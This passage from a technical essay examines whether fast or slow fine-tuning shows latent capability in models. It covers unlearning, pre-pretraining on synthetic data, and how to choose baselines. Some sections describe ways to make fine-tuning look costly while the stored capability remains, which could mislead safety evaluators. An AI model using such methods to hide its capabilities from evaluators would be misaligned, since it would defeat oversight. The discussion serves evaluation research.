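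They then trained each unlearned model for 50 steps on 20 images of the forgotten kind and counted how many such images it produced afterwards. For comparison, they did the same with a model retrained without any images of that kind. The table shows how much each group regained, with the retrained model's gain set to 1.

| Forgotten images | Unlearned models | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The digit 1 | 0 to 0.32 | 1 |
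| Male faces | 1.33 to 1.53 | 1 |

Every unlearned model regained more than the retrained one on faces, which usually indicates that some of the removed capability remained. On digits, they all regained less than a third as much as the retrained model. Mandal and Gottwald measured each figure in a single run with 128 generated images, so the exact values are uncertain.

Recovery on digits was probably slow because unlearning moved the weights to a point from which it is hard to relearn to produce 1's. They interpret the slowness as a sign that unlearning succeeded, but the retrained model had never seen a 1, and unlearning can't leave a model with less information about 1's than that, so the slowness must have another cause. The model that regained nothing is an extreme case, because its unlearning method had damaged it so badly that its images were unrecognizable.

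If unlearning can leave an obstacle, a savings ratio of 1 no longer shows that nothing remains. Suppose that leftover knowledge reduces the work of relearning to a fraction $r$, and that an obstacle makes the remaining work $h$ times as slow. Then

$$C_{ft} = r \, h \, C_{new} \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = \frac{1}{r\,h}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $h = 5$, the two effects cancel and $S$ is 1. The model has kept most of what it needs but relearns no faster than a model that never had the skill. An Anamnesis Index of 1 could likewise come from complete removal or from partial removal plus an obstacle.

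### Measuring the delay

Some researchers try to make relearning slow on purpose. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure slowness by adding up the model's errors while it relearns:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} (e_t - e^*)$$

Here $e_t$ is the error on the removed data after $t$ steps and $e^*$ is the error the model would eventually reach. This score depends on both how much excess error the model starts with and how fast it learns. A model that starts with an excess error of 1 and halves it at every step has a total close to 2. A second model that starts at 0.5 and learns at the same rate has a total close to 1 because it has less to learn.

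For plain gradient descent on a convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), Tran and Woo prove that

$$\text{delay} \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \, (L_0 - L^*)$$

$L_0 - L^*$ is how far the loss has to fall, and $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. A high ratio makes gradient descent slow, because steps small enough to be stable in the steepest direction make little progress in the shallowest. Neither factor directly measures what the model has stored. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so for them it is only a guide.

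Tran and Woo's unlearning method is designed to raise both factors. It increases the loss on the removed data and mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step. Lee and colleagues use nearly the same noise operation to erase stored structure, but Tran and Woo justify it as a way to narrow the valley. Relearning should be slower under either explanation, so its speed alone can't show which is right. This problem doesn't arise with Lee and colleagues' random student, because it never learned any Korean.

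In most of Tran and Woo's tests on image classifiers, the retrained model was still the slowest to relearn. In one test, its delay was 44.9, compared with 30.8 for a method that trains on random labels and 4.3 for further training on the data to be kept. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model, where a new method slows relearning more than older methods do but less than retraining does. The digit models are an exception so far, but they show that the comparison can fail.

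The delay also depends on the optimizer. Tran and Woo tested their method on the image generator Stable Diffusion with Adam, a common optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The models with their additions relearned slightly faster than those without. An evaluator who had tried only plain gradient descent might have expected the opposite.

### Why slow fine-tuning need not mean absence

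The simplest explanation for slow relearning is a poor choice of training settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the smallest learning rate, seven of the nine versions made with earlier unlearning methods were still well short of recovery after 510 steps, but at the largest, all nine recovered within 70. Lee and colleagues avoided this error by trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result.

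A developer can also design a model to defeat such a search. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, wanted fine-tuning on a forbidden task to cost at least as much as training from scratch. In the terms used here, they were aiming for a savings ratio of 1 or less against a from-scratch model. Their method repeats two stages:

1. It simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on the forbidden task, then changes the model's starting weights so that the attacker would end up with a worse result.
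2. It trains the model on its original task, so that normal performance doesn't suffer.

Deng and colleagues designed a process to trap a model in a state that training can't easily escape, so that it is hard to fine-tune for a forbidden task. They tried it on image classifiers and generators with three fine-tuning methods and five optimizers, and report that fine-tuning the protected models took about as much training as starting from scratch, or more. By the savings test, such a model would have no latent capability for the forbidden task. That could be correct, since the process may have destroyed features the task needs, but the trapped model may still contain many of them.

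*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes pre-training only a small subset of a model's weights and keeping secret which ones they are. The developer can fine-tune the released model by updating that subset, but anyone else has to update all the weights, which makes training unstable. The same model could therefore have a high savings ratio for its developer and a low one for an outside evaluator.

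Rosati and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample, a way to slow down fine-tuning without changing what a model does. They greatly increase how strongly one layer stretches some components of its input, then add a layer that reverses the increase, so the model's outputs stay the same. But the loss now curves much more steeply in some directions, which forces anyone fine-tuning the model to take smaller steps.

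For example, suppose the steepest direction has a curvature of 10 and the useful one a curvature of 1. A safe learning rate is 1/10, so each step removes 10% of the remaining error in the useful direction, and about 22 steps remove 90% of it. If the steepest curvature rises to 10,000, the safe learning rate falls to 1/10,000. The useful direction still has a curvature of 1, but removing 90% of the error in it takes about 23,000 steps.

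This could happen to a model with any hidden skill. Fine-tuning would take a thousand times as much training, and the savings ratio would fall by the same factor, even though the model still had everything it had stored. Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who knows enough about the change can restore fast training by making the model somewhat larger. Their proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing down training, including their own. A low savings ratio may therefore last only until someone finds the right way to train the model.

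Fast relearning is less likely to mislead than slow relearning. If a model relearns much faster than a good model trained on filtered data, something must explain its advantage, but slow relearning can have many causes. An evaluator can rule out some of them by fine-tuning the same model on an unrelated task that it has never learned. This test would detect the change that Rosati and colleagues make, because it slows training on every task, but the test might miss a method like SOPHON, which targets one task.

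Researchers can also look for stored information without fine-tuning the whole model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examines the layer just before a model's output and finds that information about removed data can remain recoverable there even when the model seems from its outputs to have forgotten it. The study compares the model with others retrained without the data, because a model that never saw the data may also represent it in a useful way. It uses a range of retrained models because training involves chance.

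## Savings after pre-training that taught nothing about the task

A model that quickly relearns Korean has at least seen Korean before. The savings test has a bigger problem if training unrelated to the task can also give a model a head start. Researchers have found such head starts in image classifiers first trained on meaningless labels, and possibly in language models first trained on strings of brackets.

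### Images with random labels

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on small photographs with random labels, so one picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". A network can't learn to recognize anything from such labels and can only memorize them. In one experiment, the researchers trained VGG16, a standard image network of the time, on 20,000 randomly labeled images. They then trained it on 25,000 new images and compared it with a VGG16 network that started from random weights.

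With suitable settings, the pre-trained network learned the new images faster, whether their labels were real or random. The result for new random labels is a clear counterexample to the savings test. No rule connected those images to their labels, so no network could have had a capability for the task beforehand, but the savings ratio was still above 1 when measured in training steps. (Excess description length should avoid this error, since it is about zero for random labels.)

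Pre-training may have sped up learning simply by making the weights larger, which can have the same effect as raising the learning rate. To rule this out, Maennel and colleagues scaled each layer's weights back to their initial norm, a measure of their overall size. VGG16 and a simpler network still learned faster. The researchers didn't rescale ResNet18 because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions. Larger weights may therefore explain some of ResNet18's speed-ups, which were the most consistent.

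### What the network learned from the images

The labels were meaningless, but the images still had structure that the network could learn. The first layer of an image network applies a set of small filters to every patch of the picture. In photographs, neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so patches differ a lot in overall brightness and much less in fine checkered detail. A new network's filters are random and favor no pattern. After training on random labels, the filters as a group vary along the same patterns as the patches do. Maennel and colleagues call this covariance alignment.

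They proved that it happens in an idealized case in which the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centered on zero. Neither the starting weights nor the random labels single out any pattern, so any pattern that stands out in the filters after training must come from the images.

One experiment tested whether alignment explained the faster learning by replacing a small network's trained filters with random ones drawn with the same covariance. The random filters gave the same benefit as pre-training, to within measurement error.

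They also computed starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without training on any labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, a network with these weights classified 40% of test images correctly, compared with 31% for a network that started from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%. The computed weights worked as well as three layers copied from a network trained on random labels.

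### When random labels slowed learning

Pre-training on random labels could also make a network learn the new task more slowly. This happened to VGG16 when the researchers used 50 random classes instead of 5 and started from somewhat larger weights. Many neurons in the later layers stopped responding to most images as soon as training on the new labels began. The neurons in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, and training can't correct a neuron that always outputs zero, so the network had fewer working neurons for the new task. In a smaller network, widening one layer from 64 to 1,024 neurons reduced the problem.

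The results on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, were mixed. In one set of experiments with relatively few images, only ResNet18, whose weights the researchers had not rescaled, learned faster than a fresh network. VGG16 learned faster in some runs and slower in others.

Even when pre-training on random labels sped up VGG16's later training on real labels, its final test accuracy was lower than that of a network trained from scratch. An evaluator could therefore find a saving with a modest target score, but the pre-trained network would never reach a target set at the other network's final accuracy.

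### The size of the weights

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) had already tested how much of a head start can come from the size of the weights alone. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and trained them to diagnose eye disease from pictures of the retina and chest conditions from X-rays. For comparison, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance, which destroyed everything the network had learned to detect in photographs.

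Networks with redrawn weights still trained considerably faster than networks with an ordinary random start, and they did better when there was little data. With 10,000 retinal images, the ResNet-50 network scored 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.4% with redrawn weights and 94.8% with pre-trained weights, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The size of the weights was therefore enough to produce about three quarters of the improvement. With 100,000 images, all three versions scored about the same.

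The effect on speed was weaker in small networks and absent for one of the five chest diagnoses. Some of the remaining benefit came from features the networks had learned, mostly in the lowest layers. Copying only the first layer sped up training more than copying any other single part of the network. But when Raghu and colleagues replaced that layer's filters with striped patterns computed from a formula, the network trained just as well, so this gain didn't require pre-training on photographs either.

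### Brackets and cellular automata

These results come from older image classifiers. The corresponding question for language models is whether they can benefit from pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on synthetic, non-linguistic data before ordinary pre-training on text.

One common source of such data is a bracket language, in which every opening bracket must be closed. With two types of brackets, `([()][])` is a valid string. In the version that researchers use most, pairs may cross, as in `([)]`. After `([`, either type of bracket can close next, but after `([)` only the square one can. To predict the next symbol, a model has to identify which earlier brackets are still open. The data used in practice has 64 or 128 types of brackets.

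Another source is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change according to the same rule. For example, each cell in a row might become 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from 00100, the next two rows are 01010 and 10001. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network with random weights, and each cell in a square grid has one of ten colors. The rule changes from one training sequence to the next, so a language model must infer the rule from earlier grids to predict later ones well.

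In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested what small models gain from first training on brackets or other simple procedures, such as sorting numbers or removing duplicates. In one test task, the model is given 30 pairs of symbols, then the first symbol of one pair, and must produce the second. The models reached 10% accuracy when they trained only on this task, but 98% when they trained on brackets first.

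The improvement depended on the order of the symbols in the synthetic data, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the training sequences. It also mostly disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which leaves the sizes of the weights unchanged. Raghu and colleagues' image networks had kept much of their advantage after a similar change. The bracket-trained models must therefore have learned something more specific than a good scale for their weights.

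Jiang and colleagues also pre-trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. After a little procedural training, these models reached the same loss as models that had none, using 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematics. The savings ratios are about 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, not counting the procedural data.

### Evidence from models with up to 7 billion parameters

Michael Hu and colleagues, who introduced pre-pretraining on bracket languages in 2025, thought it gave models a bias toward the structure of grammar. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Some of the models trained on brackets for 500 steps, or about 1.05 billion tokens, before ordinary pre-training.

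The researchers compared average scores on ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense, using three model sizes and four mixtures of training text. Training on brackets raised the average by at least 0.6 points in nine of the 12 combinations, with a mean gain of 1.6 points in those nine. Models that spent the extra 500 steps on ordinary text instead did about as well as models with no extra phase, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

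Their largest reported saving comes from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Marin, a mixture of web text with some code and mathematics. With initial training on brackets, the model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text. Without it, the model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of text, a savings ratio of at least 84/63, or 1.33. Counting the bracket tokens lowers this bound to 1.31.

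The saving was smaller on C4, a dataset of web text. The bracket-trained model scored 55.2 after 63 billion tokens, but the model without brackets had passed that score by the time it had trained on 84 billion. The researchers tested only Marin at 7 billion parameters, and the average gain was 0.6 points.

### Retrieval or grammar

If brackets had taught the models something like grammar, their scores should have improved on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one of two sentences. Yamaguchi and colleagues called a gain stable if its average was larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints. By this standard, the BLiMP gain was stable in only one of the 12 combinations, while the gain on the ten benchmarks was stable in ten of the 12.

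Retrieval improved more often. In the retrieval test, a text lists nouns and later repeats the list, which a model should predict well if it can look back. Pre-training on brackets lowered the loss in all 12 combinations, and the improvement was stable in seven. Among the ten benchmarks, the largest gains were on tasks that depend on an earlier passage, such as predicting the last word of a story.

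The researchers also compared different kinds of synthetic data in the 3-billion-parameter models. Training on crossing brackets raised the benchmark average by 1.3 points, cellular automata by 1.2 and another bracket language by 0.9. All three require the model to find a particular earlier position. Training the model to remove duplicates, which only requires keeping track of which symbols have already appeared, lowered the average by 7.2 points.

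This is better evidence for retrieval than for grammar, but it isn't conclusive. The retrieval score averages the loss over the whole text, so it could improve without the model recalling the list any better. When the researchers repeated the main 3-billion-parameter experiment with three random seeds, the benchmark gain appeared with all three, but retrieval improved with only two. Jiang and colleagues had found that removing duplicates helped models learn English and Java. Their sequences had at most 128 tokens, while the later experiment used 2,048 numbers per document, so its poor result may have come from the setup.

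Some results have no explanation yet. Pre-training on brackets did not help the 3-billion-parameter model on OLMo3, a mixture that includes academic papers. On Marin, removing the web text and leaving only code and mathematics reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2.

### A better start for the baseline

A month later, *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit can depend on how the comparison model is initialized. The paper repeated an experiment from *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, in which Dan Lee and colleagues had reported that automata lowered perplexity by 8.6%. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

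Stern's group trained a 400-million-parameter model on 164 million tokens of automata and then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity was 5.4% lower than without the automata. This gain was smaller than the original paper's, possibly because that paper didn't specify every detail of the model and data.

They then changed the initial values of the token embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. The original code drew these values with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing it to 0.02, the value used for most of the other weights, improved the model without automata by 9.0%. With the same change, the model with automata did no better than the one without.

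If the original baseline had a perplexity of 100, adding automata would lower it to 94.6, and changing the embeddings without adding automata would lower it to 91.0.

The embeddings from the automata phase can't have caused the original gain, because the researchers replaced them with new random ones before training on text. Only the inner layers carried over. The automata phase may have mainly prepared those layers to handle embeddings that were too large. The researchers didn't search again for the best amount of automata data after changing the embeddings, so this experiment alone doesn't show that training on automata is useless with better initial embeddings.

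Jiang and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained weights, which tests whether the sizes of those weights are enough to produce the benefit. Using a better initialization tests whether the baseline was slow for a reason unrelated to the synthetic data, and their results could fail this test even if they pass the shuffling test.

### Extra compute or the same compute

It also matters whether the synthetic phase comes on top of the usual training or replaces part of it. In an additive comparison, both models get the same amount of text and one also gets synthetic data. In a compute-matched comparison, both models have the same total compute $C$. If a share $\alpha$ goes to synthetic data, then

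$$C = \alpha C + (1-\alpha)C$$

and only the second part is left for text. An additive comparison shows whether the synthetic data helps at all, while a compute-matched one shows whether it helps more than additional training on text.

Stern and colleagues ran additive comparisons on a 336-million-parameter model with three ways of initializing the weights. With 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, both brackets and automata lowered the loss below that of the best baseline. The best automata result with 50 million tokens of text used an extra 500 million tokens of synthetic data.

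With 1 billion tokens of text, the benefit of pre-pretraining disappeared under the best initialization but persisted under the other two. A researcher who had tried only one of those two could have concluded that pre-pretraining still worked at this scale.

In the compute-matched experiments, pre-pretraining never gave a lower loss on web text than spending all of the compute on text. These experiments covered three situations:

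- **Scarce text:** With only 100 million tokens of text available, it was better to read the same text again than to spend 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute on synthetic data.
- **Plentiful text:** At three compute budgets, the researchers searched for the best model size and training settings for each method. No synthetic dataset beat the baseline, and none showed signs of catching up as compute grew.
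- **A long training run:** An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens did no better when 1% of the tokens were brackets or automata.

The losses were often very close. At the largest of the three budgets, the baseline's loss was 0.8733 bits per byte of text, and the models with synthetic data had losses between 0.8751 and 0.8772.

A few benchmark scores favored pre-pretraining. At the smallest budget, starting with a synthetic dataset in which names refer back to earlier values raised the average on 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to as much as 0.108. But starting with a small amount of C4 web text raised it to 0.106, so the synthetic data may not have caused the gain.

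### What happened to the skills learned first

Stern and colleagues also tracked how well models predicted the synthetic data after training switched to text, and found that the predictions began to get worse immediately. Even models first trained on computer code got worse at predicting code, although many of the same words appear in ordinary text. Mixing the synthetic data into every batch prevented this forgetting but didn't significantly improve every model's predictions of web text.

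The researchers interpret the forgetting as a sign that later training overwrites what the model learned first. They may be right, but Lee, Foote and colleagues' bilingual model also seemed to have lost its Korean, which it then relearned quickly. A better test of what was left would be to retrain a model on brackets after its text phase and compare it with one that had never seen brackets.

### What stands in the dispute

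| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Average of ten benchmarks | Loss on web text |
| Largest model | 7 billion parameters | 881 million parameters |
| Text for training | 21 to 100 billion tokens | 50 million to 50 billion tokens |
| Initialization | One method | Three in the additive tests, one in the compute-matched tests |
| Synthetic phase | Additional | Additional in some tests, part of a fixed budget in others |

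How compute is counted can't explain the whole disagreement. The 21 billion tokens saved on Marin are about 20 times the number used in the bracket phase, so there would still be a saving in a compute-matched comparison.

The choice of measure may explain some of it. If training on brackets mainly improves retrieval, it could help on questions that depend on an earlier passage while barely changing the average loss, because most tokens don't require long-range retrieval. But Stern's group also ran benchmarks on the 881-million-parameter model and found no improvement.

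The most important open question about the larger models is whether a better initialization method would reduce or eliminate the saving, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same method throughout. However, Stern's group didn't train any models with 3 billion parameters, and the benefit on Marin at that size was nearly the same with all three random seeds.

The best-supported finding is that extra synthetic training lowers the loss when text is very scarce, even compared with a well-initialized baseline. For models below a billion parameters, there is good evidence that it doesn't lower the loss more than spending the same compute on text. Larger models given synthetic training did outperform their baselines, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the synthetic data and how much from a weak baseline.

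### Three sources of savings

A saving can come from easier optimization, from general-purpose operations or from content specific to the task. Redrawing an image network's weights at random, at their pre-trained scale, makes optimization easier without teaching the network anything. Training on brackets can give a model a general-purpose operation, such as finding an earlier symbol. The test is meant to detect only savings from task-specific content, such as a model's knowledge of Korean or of the rules of chess.

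To separate them, an evaluator can use several comparison models with the same target score. Let $C_{ord}$ be the cost for a from-scratch model with an ordinary initialization, $C_{good}$ the cost for one with a good initialization, and $C_{filt}$ the cost for a filtered-data model. Then

$$S = \frac{C_{ord}}{C_{ft}} = \frac{C_{ord}}{C_{good}} \times \frac{C_{good}}{C_{filt}} \times \frac{C_{filt}}{C_{ft}}$$

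Suppose the comparison models need 100,000, 40,000 and 2,000 examples, and the tested model needs 400. The savings ratio is 100,000 / 400 = 250, or 2.5 × 20 × 5. Better initialization accounts for the factor of 2.5 and general pre-training for the factor of 20. Only the factor of 5 is evidence that the model learned something specific to this task.

This division is imprecise. Pre-training can make optimization easier in ways that no known initialization matches, and that benefit would count toward the factor of 20. The factors can also depend on each other. In the experiment with 9 billion tokens of text, pre-training on automata gave a 5.4% improvement with the original embeddings and none with the better ones. Covariance alignment is hard to classify because it makes optimization easier but depends on the kind of images the network has seen.

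Pre-pretraining on synthetic data gave savings ratios of only about 1.2 to 1.8, far below those of the retrained chess models. But a head start without task content can be larger. The low ratios come from long training runs, and savings often shrink as the amount of training data grows, as they did for Python. Evaluators usually fine-tune on far less data. In Jiang and colleagues' test with pairs of symbols, models without bracket training were still at 10% accuracy when their training ended, while bracket-trained models had reached 98%, so with a target score of 90%, the experiment would give only a lower bound on the savings ratio.

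## Choosing the comparison model and its training budget

A model trained on brackets is one of several comparison models an evaluator could use. The table lists six, each useful for answering a different question.

| Comparison model | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model of the same size | How much does all of the earlier training save? | General knowledge, such as English, counts toward the saving |
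| Best from-scratch model of any size | How much does the tested model save someone who could build any model for the task? | The evaluator has to search over sizes and designs |
| Filtered-data model | How much does earlier training on the target material save? | It needs its own pre-training, and someone must decide what to filter |
| Earlier checkpoint of the tested model | How much did the training after that checkpoint save? | The checkpoint may already have seen the target material |
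| Model pre-trained on content-free data | Is the saving larger than brackets or similar data can produce? | General knowledge still counts toward the saving |
| Full repeat of pre-training | How much does it save to have the tested model at all? | Almost any fine-tuning is cheap by comparison |

Large and small comparison models can give very different savings ratios if the evaluator measures savings in compute. Training a language model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6PD$ arithmetic operations. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model needs 100 million tokens to learn a task from random weights, which takes $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A 100-million-parameter model might need three times as many tokens but only $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about 23 times fewer. A savings ratio of 200 against the large model would then be less than 9 against the small one.

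An evaluator worried about misuse should compare the tested model with the cheapest alternative, because an attacker without access to the tested model would look for that. An evaluator who wants to find out what the tested model learned before fine-tuning would do better with a comparison model of the same size and design, so that neither can cause the difference in how much training the two models need.

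### The prerequisite problem

Suppose a model needs $10^{12}$ tokens to learn English and then another $10^8$ to learn a certain skill. Models A and B both know English but fail when asked to use the skill. A has never seen the skill and needs all $10^8$ tokens of fine-tuning. B learned most of it during pre-training and needs only $10^4$.

| Comparison model | Tokens it needs | Ratio for A | Ratio for B |
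|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch model | $10^{12} + 10^8$ | about $10^4$ | about $10^8$ |
| Filtered-data model that knows English | $10^8$ | 1 | $10^4$ |

With a threshold of 100, both models pass the test when compared with random weights, although A had learned nothing about the skill. Only B passes when compared with the filtered-data model.

A's high ratio comes entirely from English. If the prerequisites cost $E$ tokens and the skill costs $K$, a model that has the prerequisites but not the skill gets a ratio of

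$$S = \frac{E + K}{K} = 1 + \frac{E}{K}$$

against random weights. The easier the skill, the higher this ratio. A skill that takes a million tokens would give a ratio of about a million, and A would fall below the threshold of 100 only if the skill took more than about $10^{10}$ tokens to learn. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. A threshold of $10^5$ would separate A from B here, but a model like A would pass it on the million-token skill.

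These numbers are based on the assumption that the from-scratch model has to learn all of English first, but many tasks require much less. For example, a model can sort tweets by mood fairly well if it knows which words tend to be positive or negative. The real ratio for such a task would therefore be lower, though the error would still be in the same direction.

### Deciding what to filter

A filtered-data model solves the prerequisite problem only if the filter removes the right material. Unlearning researchers can often avoid this difficulty. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz et al., 2024) describes a competition in which teams had to remove some people's photographs from a model that guesses ages from faces. The ideal result is the model $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S})$, trained from scratch on everything except those photographs, where $\mathcal{A}$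 is the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ the full dataset and $\mathcal{S}$ the photographs to forget. The organizers knew exactly which photographs were in $\mathcal{S}$, but nobody has a similar list of the documents that teach a model to write exploits or diagnose heart disease.

Suppose the skill in the example is diagnosing rare heart conditions, which requires general medical knowledge that takes $10^{10}$ tokens to learn. If the filter removes all medical text, the comparison model needs $10^{10} + 10^8$ tokens to learn the skill. Model A, which knows general medicine but nothing about rare heart conditions, then has a ratio of 101, which exceeds the threshold of 100. Removing the prerequisites along with the skill therefore brings back the error that the filtered-data model was supposed to prevent.

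A filter can also remove too little. If it leaves in enough case reports that the comparison model needs only $10^5$ tokens of further training, B's ratio falls to 10 and B fails the test, even though it has the skill.

An evaluator can train two comparison models, one with a narrow filter on its training data and one with a broad filter. If the tested model passes against both, the result doesn't depend on which filter is used. If it passes only against the broadly filtered model, the evaluator has to decide whether general medicine is part of the capability. Either answer can be reasonable, but claiming that a model can diagnose rare heart conditions is different from claiming that it can learn to diagnose them quickly because it knows medicine.

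Training is also partly random. Triantafillou and colleagues compare many retrained models with many unlearned ones because the same procedure produces slightly different weights each time. A single filtered-data model might learn the skill unusually fast or slowly, but each additional model requires another round of pre-training. The unlearning competition they report on limited each method to about 20% of the time retraining would take, since the purpose of unlearning is to avoid retraining. The savings test still requires retraining because its baseline is a retrained model.

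Using an earlier checkpoint takes much less compute than training a filtered-data model, if the developer has saved a checkpoint. It works well when the target material entered the training data late. For example, if a developer added medical case reports only in the last tenth of pre-training, a checkpoint from just before that would be close to a filtered-data model. More often, developers mix all their data from the start, so a checkpoint from halfway through has already been trained on about half the target material.

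### Longer training in the ImageNet case

After choosing a comparison model, the evaluator has to decide how long to train it. Research on object detection shows how much this can matter. For years, researchers usually built detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture, from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They widely believed that a good detector was hard to train from random weights. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that the from-scratch detectors mostly needed more training time.

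Kaiming He and colleagues trained detectors on COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training images. People usually fine-tuned a pre-trained network on it for 90,000 or 180,000 training steps. He and colleagues tried five schedules, from 180,000 to 540,000 steps. The table shows the average precision of their smaller network, ResNet-50. This score depends on how many objects the detector finds and how well its boxes fit them.

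| Iterations | From random weights | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

A larger network, ResNet-101, gave a similar result. The from-scratch version scored lower than the fine-tuned version on the shortest training schedule (38.2 vs. 41.8) but higher on the longest (42.7 vs. 42.2).

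An evaluator could draw three different conclusions from the ResNet-50 scores, depending on the stopping rule:

- **Equal compute:** After 180,000 iterations each, the pre-trained network is 3.5 points ahead. After 540,000 each, it is 0.2 points behind.
- **Training until the score stops improving:** The two end up about equal, so pre-training seems to have added nothing.
- **Cost to a target score:** The pre-trained network reaches 40.3 in 180,000 iterations, and the other network passes that score on the 360,000-iteration schedule, so the savings ratio is about 2.

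Only the third rule gives a savings ratio, and that ratio depends on the target. With a target of 40.9, the ratio is 540,000/360,000, or 1.5. With a target of 41.1, it is 1, and the pre-trained network never reaches 41.3. These ratios are rough because He and colleagues tried only five schedules, and gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be due to chance.

To measure these costs, an evaluator needs a separate run for each budget, rather than scores taken from the middle of one long run. He et al. lowered the learning rate near the end of every schedule, and the score jumped each time. A network halfway through the longest schedule hasn't had that jump yet, so it scores lower than a network that has just finished a schedule half as long.

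### An obstacle that affected only the fresh networks

More training was enough only because He and colleagues also fixed a problem with batch normalization. Image networks at the time usually used this method, which rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch of images. Detectors use large images, so only a few fit in memory at once, and averages over so few images are unreliable. A fine-tuned network can instead use the averages from its pre-training, which a network starting from random weights doesn't have.

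In both kinds of network, He and colleagues replaced this method with others that work with few images per device. Without this change, an evaluator could have measured a large saving that came mostly from stored averages. The oversized embeddings that Stern's group found in a language-model baseline are a similar case.

Pre-training also helped less on tasks that depend on exact positions, such as locating points on the human body. On that task, the from-scratch network scored 65.6 and the pre-trained one 65.5 after the same 180,000 iterations. ImageNet's labels name the main object in a photograph but don't give its position, so it makes sense that training on them saved little here.

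### When longer training wasn't enough

He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO images. They used a separate dataset, PASCAL VOC, as a further test.

| Training images | From random weights | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 from COCO | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 from COCO | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 from COCO | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 from COCO | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 15,000 from PASCAL VOC | 77.6 | 82.7 |

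With 10,000 images, the from-scratch network needed 220,000 iterations to nearly match the score that the pre-trained one reached in 60,000, or about 3.7 times as many. With 3,500 or fewer images, it never caught up. It also never caught up on PASCAL VOC, even with 15,000 images. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect this is because PASCAL VOC images show fewer objects, 2.3 on average compared with about 7 in COCO.

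With 1,000 images, the from-scratch network fit its training data as well as the pre-trained network but performed much worse on new images. Like the from-scratch Python models, it was limited by data rather than compute. The ratio of from-scratch to fine-tuning iterations therefore rises from about 2 to infinity as the dataset shrinks, even though the pre-trained network is the same in every case.

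Two networks with the same score may work differently. *Understanding the Effects of Pre-Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) found that detectors trained from scratch and detectors fine-tuned from ImageNet behave differently even when their accuracy is similar. The savings test compares only how much training each network needs to reach a score, so it can't detect such differences.

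### Searching equally hard for good settings

An evaluator who tries 20 learning rates for the tested model and one for the comparison model will probably overestimate the saving. Kaiming He and colleagues deliberately gave their pre-trained network a similar advantage. For the smaller datasets, they searched for the settings that suited it best, then used the same settings for the network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch still caught up when the dataset had 10,000 or more images, and this finding is more convincing because the settings favored the pre-trained network.

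The same bias would weaken a claim that pre-training helped. With 1,000 images, He and colleagues ran a separate search for the from-scratch network's settings, which raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4. That was still well below the pre-trained network's 9.9, so poor settings explain only part of the gap.

An evaluator who can't tune both models equally thoroughly should put more effort into the one whose better performance would weaken the conclusion they expect to draw. This is the comparison model if they want to show that a capability was latent, and the tested model if they want to show that it was absent, because a poor fine-tuning method can make a latent capability look missing.

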